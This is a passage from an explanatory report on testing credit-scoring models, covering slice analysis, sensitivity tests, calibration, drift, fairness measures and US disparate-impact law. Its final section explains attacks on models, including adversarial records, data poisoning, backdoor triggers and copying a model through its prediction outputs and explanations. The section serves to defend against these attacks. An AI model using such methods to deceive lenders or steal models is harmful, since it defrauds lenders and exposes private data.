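The main danger in testing many slices of the data is that some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of customer. In a slice of 20 customers, it will get five or more wrong about 4% of the time, so about 43 of 1,000 such slices will seem to have an accuracy of 75% or less. On one dataset, AutoSlicer tested 30,000 slices and reported 317. A significance threshold of 0.01 could flag up to about 300 of them by chance. Some of the 317 are probably real problems, since the count leaves out slices that lie inside other flagged ones, but the threshold doesn't separate them from the chance findings.

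A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum slice size or by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000003. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. The simplest safeguard is to test the reported slices again on new rows, where most false alarms disappear. Repeating the search can also show how much its results vary by chance. On census data, three versions of the AutoSlicer search reported 303, 316 and 374 slices, and Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the random resampling.

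Even when a model's weakness on a slice is real, it may not be fixable, because outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others, as with the customers who were one month late. The developer should therefore check whether any other model does better on the slice.

Recent research has concentrated on images, which lack ready-made columns. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to propose attributes such as lighting or background and tag every image. It then searches combinations of tags, ignoring slices with fewer than ten images. To repair the model, it picks new training images that match the worst slices. The researchers report better repairs than earlier methods. They also found about 500 weak slices in CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, far more than a team could investigate one by one.

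*CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that developers often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb. It proposes a criterion that selected roughly five to ten slices in its experiments, but leaves the link between finding slices and repairing the model to future work. The evidence that programs can find slices where a model performs poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that finding them leads to better models, especially for tabular data.

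### Changing the inputs

Residuals only measure how a model performs on people already in the data, so analysts use sensitivity analysis to see what it would predict for others. Hall (2019) took a constrained model with about 100 trees and gave every test customer the same PAY_0, trying values from −2 to 10. The average predicted risk was 17% at −2, 18% at −1 and 0, and 26% at 1. It jumped to 56% at 2 and stayed there for higher values.

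The effect on one person can be larger. In the teaching notebook, the lowest predicted risk of default for any customer was 3.8%. When Hall changed that customer's latest payment to two months late and left everything else the same, the predicted risk rose to 58.9%. Five good months and a credit limit of NT$500,000 did little to offset one bad status. This is stronger evidence than the error table that the model relies too heavily on the latest payment status.

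Hall then removed PAY_0, and the average risk fell to 17%, as low as for the best status. The data contain no missing values, so the model could not have learned what a missing status means. The software apparently sent customers with a missing status down the lower-risk side of each split on PAY_0. One 24-year-old customer, who was two months late and later defaulted, had a predicted risk of 59.5%. With her status missing, it would have been 15.1%, well below a 25% threshold.

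To simulate a recession, a developer can edit the data so that many customers are late at once. Hall's data never go beyond eight months late, but his model's predictions remained stable up to ten because the constraints kept the predicted risk from falling again. Setting everyone to two months late raised the average log loss for customers who had paid to 0.81, from 0.17 when everyone had a status of 0. The test keeps the old outcomes, although more people would default in a real recession, so it shows what happens if people fall behind but still pay.

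Hall also tried 10,000 combinations of two repayment statuses and two payment amounts for the 24-year-old customer. When PAY_0 was high, large payments barely reduced the predicted risk. The model could therefore predict default for someone whose latest payment exceeded their credit limit. Hall considers such a default impossible, and that combination of values probably never occurs in the data.

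Random data can expose problems that nobody thought to look for. Hall generated a million random rows, with values up to a third beyond the observed range, and removed 15% of the values in one version. The model gave one row a risk of 0.1% even though it included a payment almost six months late, because most of its other repayment statuses were missing.

The test covered much less than it seemed to, because the code restarted the random number generator for every column. A row with a high credit limit therefore also had a high age, high bills and long delays, and all six repayment statuses were identical before the program removed any. The million rows lay along a single line from low to high values. Debugging code also needs to be checked, and here printing a few rows was enough to reveal the fault.

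### Calibration and underspecification

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of customers with a predicted risk of about 30% should default. Hall reports the 62-tree model's recall and precision at each threshold, which can be used to check its calibration. Of the 1,375 customers with a predicted risk between 20% and 30%, 23% defaulted. In every ten-point band up to 80%, the actual default rate falls inside the band. Above 80%, 117 of 151 customers (77%) defaulted, so the highest predictions may be slightly too high.

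A developer can repair poor calibration by using held-back data to fit a curve that maps predicted risks to observed rates. If the curve always rises, the ranking of customers stays the same. But a model that is calibrated overall can still overstate the risk of one group and understate that of another, so the developer also needs to check calibration separately in the segments where the model performs poorly.

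The same training process can also produce models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification. They trained models that differed only in their random seed and performed equally well on ordinary test data, but the models diverged under conditions absent from training. For example, the accuracy of eye-disease classifiers varied much more from one model to another on photographs from a new type of camera.

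Two of Hall's models show a milder form of underspecification, although they also differ in their settings and training rows. Their log losses are close, at 0.426 and 0.432, but they put the same 33-year-old customer's risk at 1.4% and 5.2%. To check for underspecification, a developer can retrain a model with several seeds and compare the results on slices, changed inputs and later data. If the results differ, adding a constraint or a new kind of training data may resolve the difference. Averaging the models makes predictions more stable but can't correct a mistake they all share.

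### Repairs and their side effects

Each fault in the Taiwan models has a plausible repair, and each repair has risks of its own.

| Fault | Repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance on PAY_0 | Remove its value from random training rows, so that the model learns to use other features | Less accurate predictions when PAY_0 is informative |
| Few customers above PAY_0 = 1 | Collect more cases or give these more weight | Extra weight magnifies the quirks of a few people |
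| Missing status treated as the best status | Train on rows with missing values, or refuse to score incomplete records | Delays for people with innocent gaps in their records |
| Default predicted after a payment above the limit | Send such cases to a person | Customers may borrow elsewhere to trigger the rule |
| Sudden defaults by good payers | Add data on income and other debts | Higher cost, less privacy and new errors |

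Hall tried the last kind of repair with the data he had. He added a feature that measures how much a customer's bills vary. AUC rose only from 0.7804 to 0.7825, and log loss barely changed. He had also allowed deeper trees, so even this small gain may not come from the feature. He concluded that real improvement would need new information, such as the ratio of debt to income.

Reweighting changes the model's predicted probabilities as well as its errors. If a developer triples the weight of every defaulter, the weighted default rate in the training data rises from 22% to 46%. The predicted risks rise too, so the developer then has to recalibrate the model.

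Monotonic constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly, as Koklev found, but they can impose a false rule. Hall set each constraint's direction from the feature's correlation with default. For the April bill, the correlation was −0.005, which is about the size that chance would produce in 30,000 rows. The constraint still prevented the predicted risk from rising as that bill increased. It is safer to constrain only features whose direction people can justify independently of the data.

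A developer can also edit the model itself, as with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model. Boosted trees are much harder to edit than additive models, because changing one split affects every customer who reaches it.

A prediction assertion checks a model's output against a business rule. Hall and Burt give the example of looking for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default. Assertions are quick to add, but they don't correct the model, and a long list of them can become as hard to understand as the model itself.

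Hall suggests replacing some inputs with missing values at the time of scoring for customers whose predictions look unreliable. This repair would make matters worse here. His sensitivity test shows that removing PAY_0 makes the model give a late payer the same risk as someone with the best status. Developers should therefore rerun all the checks after every repair, including those the old model passed.

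### Watching for drift

Hall's training and test customers come from the same months, so his tests can't show how the models would perform a year later. The inputs may drift, for example when a lender starts to attract younger customers. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change, such as when people with good records start to default in a recession.

Lenders often track the inputs with the population stability index:

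PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

The sum covers the bins of one feature. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means action is needed. Suppose the share of customers at least two months late doubles from 10% to 20%. With only two bins, late and not late, the index is 0.08, so there is no alarm. But if the model predicts a risk of 56% for late customers and 17% for the others, the average predicted risk rises from 21% to 25%. Alarms should therefore also depend on how strongly a feature affects the model's predictions, which sensitivity analysis can show in advance.

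The index can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The lender needs the true outcomes to detect that, and they may take a year or more to arrive. In the meantime, Hall and Burt suggest running a benchmark model alongside the main one and investigating when their predictions diverge. They also recommend automatic checks for unusual inputs. Neither method would catch a change that affects both models equally and leaves the inputs looking normal.

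Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift, but a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. If the old model wrongly rejected a group, the new data contain few of its members, and the retrained model may repeat the mistake. Some lenders therefore approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, accepting some extra losses to learn whether these applicants repay.

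## How is discrimination measured and reduced?

An accurate model can still approve one racial group far less often than another. American law has recognised two kinds of discrimination that could apply. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that leaves a protected group worse off, when the decision-maker either has no good business reason for the rule or could have used a less harmful one. For example, a lender that adds points to every man's score is engaging in disparate treatment. Requiring a minimum income could be disparate impact, because it will reject more women if women earn less.

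### Using race without a race column

*State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) points out that deleting the race column does not stop a model from using race, because other features can contain the same information. Suppose 1,000 applicants live in two districts. East has 400 Black and 100 White applicants, and West has 100 Black and 400 White applicants. A model that approves everyone in West and rejects everyone in East never receives data on race, yet it approves 20% of the Black applicants and 80% of the White ones.

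Training can produce such a rule without anyone intending it. Family wealth may help people keep up their payments after losing a job. If the data have no column for wealth, an applicant's district may predict default because it reflects wealth, which differs by race. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for guessing a hidden trait from an easily observed one. It harms people who differ from their group's average, such as a wealthy applicant in East. Deleting the district from the data may not help much, since property values could reveal it.

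A developer can look for proxies for race by training a second model to predict race from the lender's features. If it predicts well on new rows, the features contain information about race, though the lender's model may not use it. Switching the recorded race or sex detects only direct use, so a model with no race column will always pass the race test, even if it uses proxies. Shapley values are also unreliable, so most testing compares outcomes across whole groups.

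### Four measures of a gap

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | Protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's | 50% / 70% = 0.71 |
| Marginal effect | Comparison group's approval rate minus the protected group's | 70% − 50% = 20 points |
| Standardized mean difference (SMD) | Difference between the groups' average scores or prices, divided by the standard deviation | Interest rates of 7.0% and 6.6%, standard deviation 1 point: 0.4 |
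| Error-rate ratio | Protected group's error rate divided by the comparison group's | 30% / 15% = 2 |

An AIR of 0.71 falls below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8, which American agencies adopted for employment in 1978. Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* that it is a rule of thumb and not a law. An employer whose AIR is below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin has to rebut the evidence of discrimination. Analysts also apply the threshold to lending, though it was not written for that purpose.

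The AIR can differ widely between two cases with the same marginal effect. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 99% of another, the marginal effect is one percentage point and the AIR is 0.99, although the first group is twice as likely to be rejected. If the approval rates are 1% and 2%, the marginal effect is still one percentage point, but the AIR is 0.5.

The AIR also depends on how strict the lender is, even when the applicants' scores stay the same. Suppose both groups' credit scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the comparison group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the lender approves 90% of the comparison group, the AIR is 0.87. If it approves half, the AIR is 0.62, and if it approves 10%, the AIR is 0.37. The SMD avoids this problem because it needs no cutoff. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and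 0.8 is large.

Error-rate ratios compare people with the same true outcome. For a model of default, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-defaulters whom the model flags as defaulters. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters it misses.

### Chance and size

A gap may be due to chance, or it may be real but too small to matter. In 1977, in a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that it was due to chance. A common standard since then has been 1.96 standard deviations, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time.

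If a lender approves 10 of 20 protected applicants and 14 of 20 others, the AIR is 0.71, but the approval rates differ by only 1.3 standard deviations. If it approves 50 of 100 and 70 of 100, the AIR is the same, but the rates differ by 2.9 standard deviations. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 69% and 70% differ by 4.9 standard deviations, although the AIR is 0.99.

A gap is practically significant if it is also large enough to matter. According to Gill and colleagues, there is little agreement outside employment on how large that is. A small lender can have a serious gap that no statistical test will detect for years, so it makes sense to report the range of AIRs compatible with the data as well as whether the result is statistically significant.

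### Why the measures conflict

A lender usually can't make its warnings equally reliable for both groups and its mistakes equally common in both. Let p be a group's base rate, the share who default, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the model's precision, the share of flagged people who default.

1. The defaulters that the model catches make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the wrongly flagged payers make up p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group.
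3. Payers make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by this gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3, two groups of 2,000 people would look like this:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 1,000 | 400 |
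| Defaulters caught | 700 | 280 |
| Payers | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Payers wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A person who would have repaid is four times as likely to be rejected in the first group as in the second. The lender could instead hold the false positive rate at 10% and the false negative rate at 30% in both groups. Precision would then be 87.5% in the first group and 64% in the second, so a flagged applicant would be more likely to default in the first group. If a model catches any defaulters, its precision and both error rates can be equal across groups only when the base rates are equal or there are no false positives.

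The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Its maker replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite related proofs that equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold when base rates differ.

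The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to equalise. It also takes the base rates as given, although discrimination may have influenced them. For example, if lenders charge one group higher interest, its members have larger payments and may default more often for that reason.

### The 2020 mortgage study

Gill and colleagues applied these measures to a sample of 200,000 American home loans from 2018, which lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They trained the models on 160,338 loans and tested them on the other 39,662. The models predicted whether a loan was high-priced, meaning that its annual percentage rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. The ten features included income, loan amount, property value, and the ratios of loan to property value and of debt to income. The researchers excluded race and sex from the features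 and used them only to test for discrimination.

They trained boosted trees and a neural network, each in a free and a constrained version. In the constrained trees, the predicted chance of a high price could only rise with the two ratios and only fall with income. The constrained network was an explainable neural network (XNN), whose formula is

g(x) = μ + Σ γₖ × nₖ(βₖ₁x₁ + βₖ₂x₂ + …)

Each nₖ is a small network whose input is one weighted sum of the features. A person can plot its output as a curve, but the weighted sum is harder to interpret than the single features of a GAM.

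| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 79.5% | 0.828 | 0.252 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.5% | 0.814 | 0.259 |
| Neural network | 86.5% | 0.871 | 0.231 |
| XNN | 86.9% | 0.868 | 0.233 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because the published error rates imply that only about one loan in ten was high-priced. The constraints reduced the trees' AUC slightly and the network's AUC hardly at all. Gill and colleagues partly attribute the networks' lead to data preparation that put the trees at a disadvantage. However, they report that boosted trees without that preparation had an AUC of only about 0.81, so the preparation probably doesn't explain the lead.

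For the discrimination tests, a predicted chance of 20% or less counted as the favourable outcome. The test data included 2,608 Black and 28,361 White borrowers, and 8,301 women and 13,166 men.

| Comparison | Model | AIR | Marginal effect | SMD | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | Monotonic trees | 0.776 | 18.3 points | 0.628 | 2.10 |
| Black and White | XNN | 0.743 | 21.4 points | 0.621 | 2.45 |
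| Women and men | Monotonic trees | 0.948 | 4.1 points | 0.084 | 1.15 |
| Women and men | XNN | 0.955 | 3.6 points | 0.105 | 1.21 |

All four AIRs are significantly below 1, but only the two for Black borrowers are below 0.8. Gill and colleagues write that the values for Black borrowers would normally prompt a further review, but those for women probably would not. For women, the XNN looks slightly better by AIR and marginal effect and slightly worse by the other two measures.

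Another problem with ratios is that they can rise even when errors fall in both groups. The trees wrongly flagged 31.5% of the Black borrowers whose loans were not high-priced, and the XNN wrongly flagged 29.5%. For White borrowers, the rate fell further, from 15.0% to 12.0%, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose. The same thing happened with the false negative rates of one protected group in the researchers' simulated data. The researchers consider it a policy question which model is fairer.

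The base rates also differed. The published figures imply that roughly 22% of the Black borrowers' loans were high-priced, compared with 9% of the White borrowers'. About 39% of the XNN's flags were correct for Black borrowers and 35% for White borrowers. The flags were therefore at least as reliable for Black borrowers, but Black borrowers whose loans were not high-priced were more than twice as likely to be flagged as White borrowers with similar loans, as the formula predicts.

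The study is a good demonstration of the tests but weak evidence about discrimination by lenders. The data contain only loans that lenders granted, so they leave out people who were refused, and the features don't include credit scores. The label is a price that lenders set, so if they overcharged Black borrowers, an accurate model would predict those inflated prices. Gill and colleagues also tested only the constrained models for discrimination, so the study can't show whether the constraints widened or narrowed the gaps.

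### Repairs before, during and after training

Developers can change the data before training. Reweighing, a method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives each case the weight

(share of people in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

Suppose 200 of 400 protected borrowers and 420 of 600 others repaid, for an overall repayment rate of 62%. A protected borrower who repaid gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.62/0.2 = 1.24, and one who defaulted gets 0.76. The weights for other borrowers are 0.89 and 1.27, respectively. In the weighted data, both groups have a repayment rate of 62%. But if the original difference was real, the model may now understate the risk for one group and overstate it for the other. A second approach converts each record into a code that keeps the information that predicts the outcome but hides which group the person belongs to.

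During training, a developer can add a penalty for unequal outcomes:

total loss = log loss + λ × gap in approval rates

Suppose one model has a log loss of 0.43 and a gap of 20 points, and another has 0.44 and 10 points. The second has the lower total if λ is above 0.1, so whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second network to predict each person's group from the model's outputs, and trains the model to make those predictions fail.

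After training, a developer can change a model's decisions. Reject option classification does this for cases near the cutoff. If the lender normally rejects anyone with a risk above 25%, it might approve all protected applicants between 20% and 30% and reject everyone else in that range. A protected applicant with a risk of 28% would then get a loan, while another applicant with a risk of 22% would not. This needs no retraining and directly narrows the gap in approval rates, but it plainly treats applicants differently by group.

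Gill and colleagues list such methods but do not try them on the mortgage data. They warn that some could break American rules, and they expect regulators to be most comfortable with changes to the features, the settings or the type of model. In 2019 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared many repair methods and found that the results varied with how they split the data into training and test rows, so a method that closes a gap on one split may not close it on another.

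### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The more traditional repair is to train many models and choose one with a smaller gap. Suppose a lender's model has an AUC of 0.820 and an AIR of 0.74, and another has an AUC of 0.818 and an AIR of 0.83. The second is a less discriminatory alternative if the lender accepts that it serves the same purpose about as well. Under disparate-impact doctrine, a business reason doesn't excuse a harmful rule if an equally useful and less harmful one is available.

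Such alternatives can exist because of the Rashomon effect. Two models can be similarly accurate but affect each group differently, for example because one relies on the applicant's district and the other on payment history. Chang and colleagues' GAMs similarly differed on race. Gill and colleagues argue that lenders can now test so many models that some are likely to combine high accuracy with low discrimination.

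Their own results don't demonstrate this, because they tested two models and the more accurate one had the lower AIR for Black borrowers. When base rates differ as much as they did in the mortgage data, there may be no accurate model with an AIR close to 1. A search can remove the part of a gap that comes from arbitrary modelling choices, but not the part that any accurate prediction of the same label would reproduce. To remove that part, the lender would need better features or a different label.

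A large search can also find models that have a high AIR only by chance. With 2,608 Black borrowers in the test data, the AIR of 0.776 has a standard error of about 0.012. If a lender tested 100 models that all had a true AIR of 0.776, and their sampling errors were independent, the best would score about 0.805 on average and appear to satisfy the four-fifths guideline. Models tested on the same people share much of this error, so the real effect is smaller, but the lender should still confirm the chosen model's AIR on new data.

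A lender looking for a less discriminatory model has to decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up. Otherwise, it can reject every alternative as slightly worse. For small decision trees, a program can list every model within that accuracy limit, called the Rashomon set, and find the smallest gap between groups that any of them produces. For boosted trees or neural networks, a failed search shows only that the lender didn't find a better model.

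### Should a repair use race or sex?

Calculating an AIR requires knowing or estimating people's groups. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to the measured gaps. The dispute over using traits such as race to change a model is harder to resolve.

One argument for using a trait such as sex as a feature is that ignoring it can cause errors. Suppose a gap in employment raises the risk of default from 10% to 30% among men, but leaves it at 10% among women, who more often took the time off to care for children. If half the people with gaps are women, a model without sex as a feature predicts a 20% risk for everyone with a gap, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. Adding sex would correct both errors, but it would also give a man and a woman with identical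 records different scores. If the lender can record the reason for the gap, that is a better solution.

People also disagree about what equality requires. Baumann and Rumberger distinguish formal equality of opportunity, where people with the same relevant qualifications have the same chance, from substantive equality, where people with the same talent and ambition can achieve the same outcome. Substantive equality may justify taking past disadvantage into account, but formal equality is a reason not to reject the applicant with a 22% risk while approving the one with a 28% risk.

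Opponents extend the objection to disparate-impact liability. The White House (2025) argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* that this liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment because it requires "race-oriented policies and practices" to rebalance outcomes. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that mortgage lenders make a similar case against the state's rule, which they say pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

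A common compromise is to use the traits to test and choose models but not to score anyone, so every applicant faces the same rule. This may not avoid the legal objection, since the lender still chose the rule partly for its effect on racial groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of its racial results. Choosing among models before anyone applies differs from cancelling results that people have already earned, but a court might not find the difference decisive. The compromise is easiest to defend when the chosen model is at least as accurate as the alternatives.

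### American law in December 2026

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case, and Congress added it to employment law in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 2015 the Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lending in general but doesn't mention disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Act, contained the "effects test".

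On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible in all contexts. Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025) explains that agencies must give enforcement a low priority and that the attorney general must begin repealing or amending related civil rights regulations. The attorney general must also consider whether federal authority overrides state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 law.

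In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, though disparate treatment remains illegal. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits to define who qualifies for special credit programmes (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its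 own disparate-impact enforcement in August.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. It was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so courts could still conclude that ECOA covers disparate impact.

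State law adds to the uncertainty. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. While that rule stands, a mortgage lender there could face disparate-impact claims under state law and the Fair Housing Act over a model that the CFPB would no longer challenge.

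## How are models attacked and protected?

The tests for accuracy and discrimination do not cover deliberate attacks on the model. Some loan applicants lie, a competitor may want to copy the model, and an outsider may want to know whose records the lender used to train it. *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter of Hall, Curtis and Pandey's 2023 O'Reilly book, warns that textbook model assessment will not detect such weaknesses. The chapter cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that complexity is the worst enemy of security, and infers that needlessly complex machine learning systems are "innately insecure". If so, security is another reason to prefer readable models.

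### What an attacker can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker may want to disrupt a service, cause wrong outputs, or obtain confidential information about the data or the model. The attacks they can carry out depend on what they can access.

| Within reach | Aim | Attack | Example |
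|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A wrong decision | Evasion | An applicant misstates their income |
| Inputs | A breakdown | Energy-latency attack | Someone sends inputs that use as much computing time as possible |
| Training data | Wrong decisions, or a useless model | Data poisoning | Fraudsters build up false good records |
| Training data and inputs | A wrong decision whenever a trigger appears | Backdoor | One odd combination of values always gets approval |
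| Outputs | A copy of the model | Model extraction | A competitor records thousands of predictions |
| Outputs | Private data | Membership inference | An outsider learns that someone was in a study of a rare disease |
| Software or model files | Any of these | Model poisoning | A downloaded model contains a hidden fault |

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Developers test models against white-box attacks to see the worst case.

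### Adversarial examples in tables

To build an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a change δ to a record x that makes the model g as wrong as possible about the true outcome y:

maximise loss(g(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ r and x + δ in F

Here r limits the size of the change and F is the set of possible records. The search is almost the same as the one for a counterfactual explanation. A lender can use it to tell an applicant how to get approved, and a fraudster can use it to choose what to lie about. Repaying $3,000 reduces what an applicant owes, but forging a bank statement leaves the debt unchanged.

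With images, attackers keep δ small so that people don't notice it. With tabular data, F usually matters more. Nobody can have more open accounts than total accounts, and a monthly payment has to match the loan's amount, rate and length. An attack that ignores such rules produces records that a simple check would reject. The difficulty of changing each feature also matters, since an applicant can misstate their income more easily than alter a credit bureau's record of late payments.

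In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran attacks that obeyed such rules on three datasets. One dataset, on credit, had 28 features and nine rules. The attack first followed the slope of the loss and then used an evolutionary search, which also works on tree-based models. The table gives each model's recall before and after the attack. Recall is the percentage of cases in the class of interest (such as phishing addresses) that the model identified.

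| Model | Credit | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable to attack as boosted trees. STG, a neural network that learns to ignore some features, resisted attacks best, perhaps because an attacker had fewer features to exploit.

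Keeping a model secret may not protect it. Djilani and colleagues designed the attack using a different neural network and then tried the altered records on XGBoost, whose recall on the credit data fell to 10.2%, as low as in the direct attack. Records altered using TabPFNv2 were less effective, leaving XGBoost's recall at 32.7%.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that was unsure about 4,600 samples. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Leaving the latest repayment status blank would be a crude attack on Hall's credit model, because it made late payers look low-risk.

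### Poisoned training data

Suppose 50 customers in a lender's records share an unusual combination of features, and 20 of them defaulted. A fraud ring opens 50 accounts with the same combination and repays every loan. The group's default rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the lender, whose threshold is 25%, starts approving such customers. The ring then borrows as much as it can and disappears. In a table of 30,000 customers, the 50 false records are less than 0.2% of the rows, so overall accuracy barely changes.

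An attacker needs more rows for a larger group, so small groups are the easiest to target. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that defences against this kind of attack are fundamentally limited. An attack meant to ruin the whole model is easier to notice because it lowers the usual accuracy measures.

A backdoor is harder to find by testing. The attacker plants training rows in which a rare trigger always appears with the desired outcome, and later adds the trigger to their own application. Ordinary test rows don't contain the trigger, so the model scores normally on them.

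In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrupted the labelled rows that tabular foundation models use to make predictions. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it takes a weighted vote among similar rows, so the researchers flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others. Across 24 datasets, accuracy fell from about 88% by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for Mitra. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more accuracy than a conventional neural network retrained on the same corrupted rows.

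Models that retrain on incoming data are the most exposed. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a model can be copied with few queries. A logistic regression with d features has d coefficients and one constant. Each query that returns a probability p gives one linear equation in these unknowns, because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus the constant. Therefore d + 1 suitable queries are enough, or 24 for the 23 features of the Taiwan data. For example, if one extra month of delay raises p from 20% to 33.5%, the log-odds rise from −1.386 to −0.686, so the coefficient is 0.70.

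Decision trees need a different method because their outputs don't follow one equation. The exact probability a tree returns often identifies the leaf that a record reaches, so an attacker can vary one feature at a time and see where the leaf changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data using the commercial service BigML, then copied it with 1,150 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every test input. At BigML's prices, 1,000 queries cost between $0.10 and $5.

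Returning only decisions, without probabilities, makes copying slower. For some models, the attack then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on over 99% of possible inputs.

### What explanations give away

Explanations can make copying a model much faster. In a logistic model, a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Someone who gets these values for two applicants who differ in every feature can subtract one set from the other and solve for all 23 coefficients. Two explained predictions then reveal as much as 24 unexplained ones. Reason codes that name only the top few features reveal far less.

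Counterfactuals reveal where a model's decision changes. For a linear model, the shortest straight-line path from a rejected applicant to approval meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so if the applicant can change every feature freely, one counterfactual is enough to determine the whole boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of targeted queries recovers the model's exact parameters. How many are needed depends on how the lender measures distance and on how robust its counterfactuals are, because a safety margin, for example, hides the boundary's exact position.

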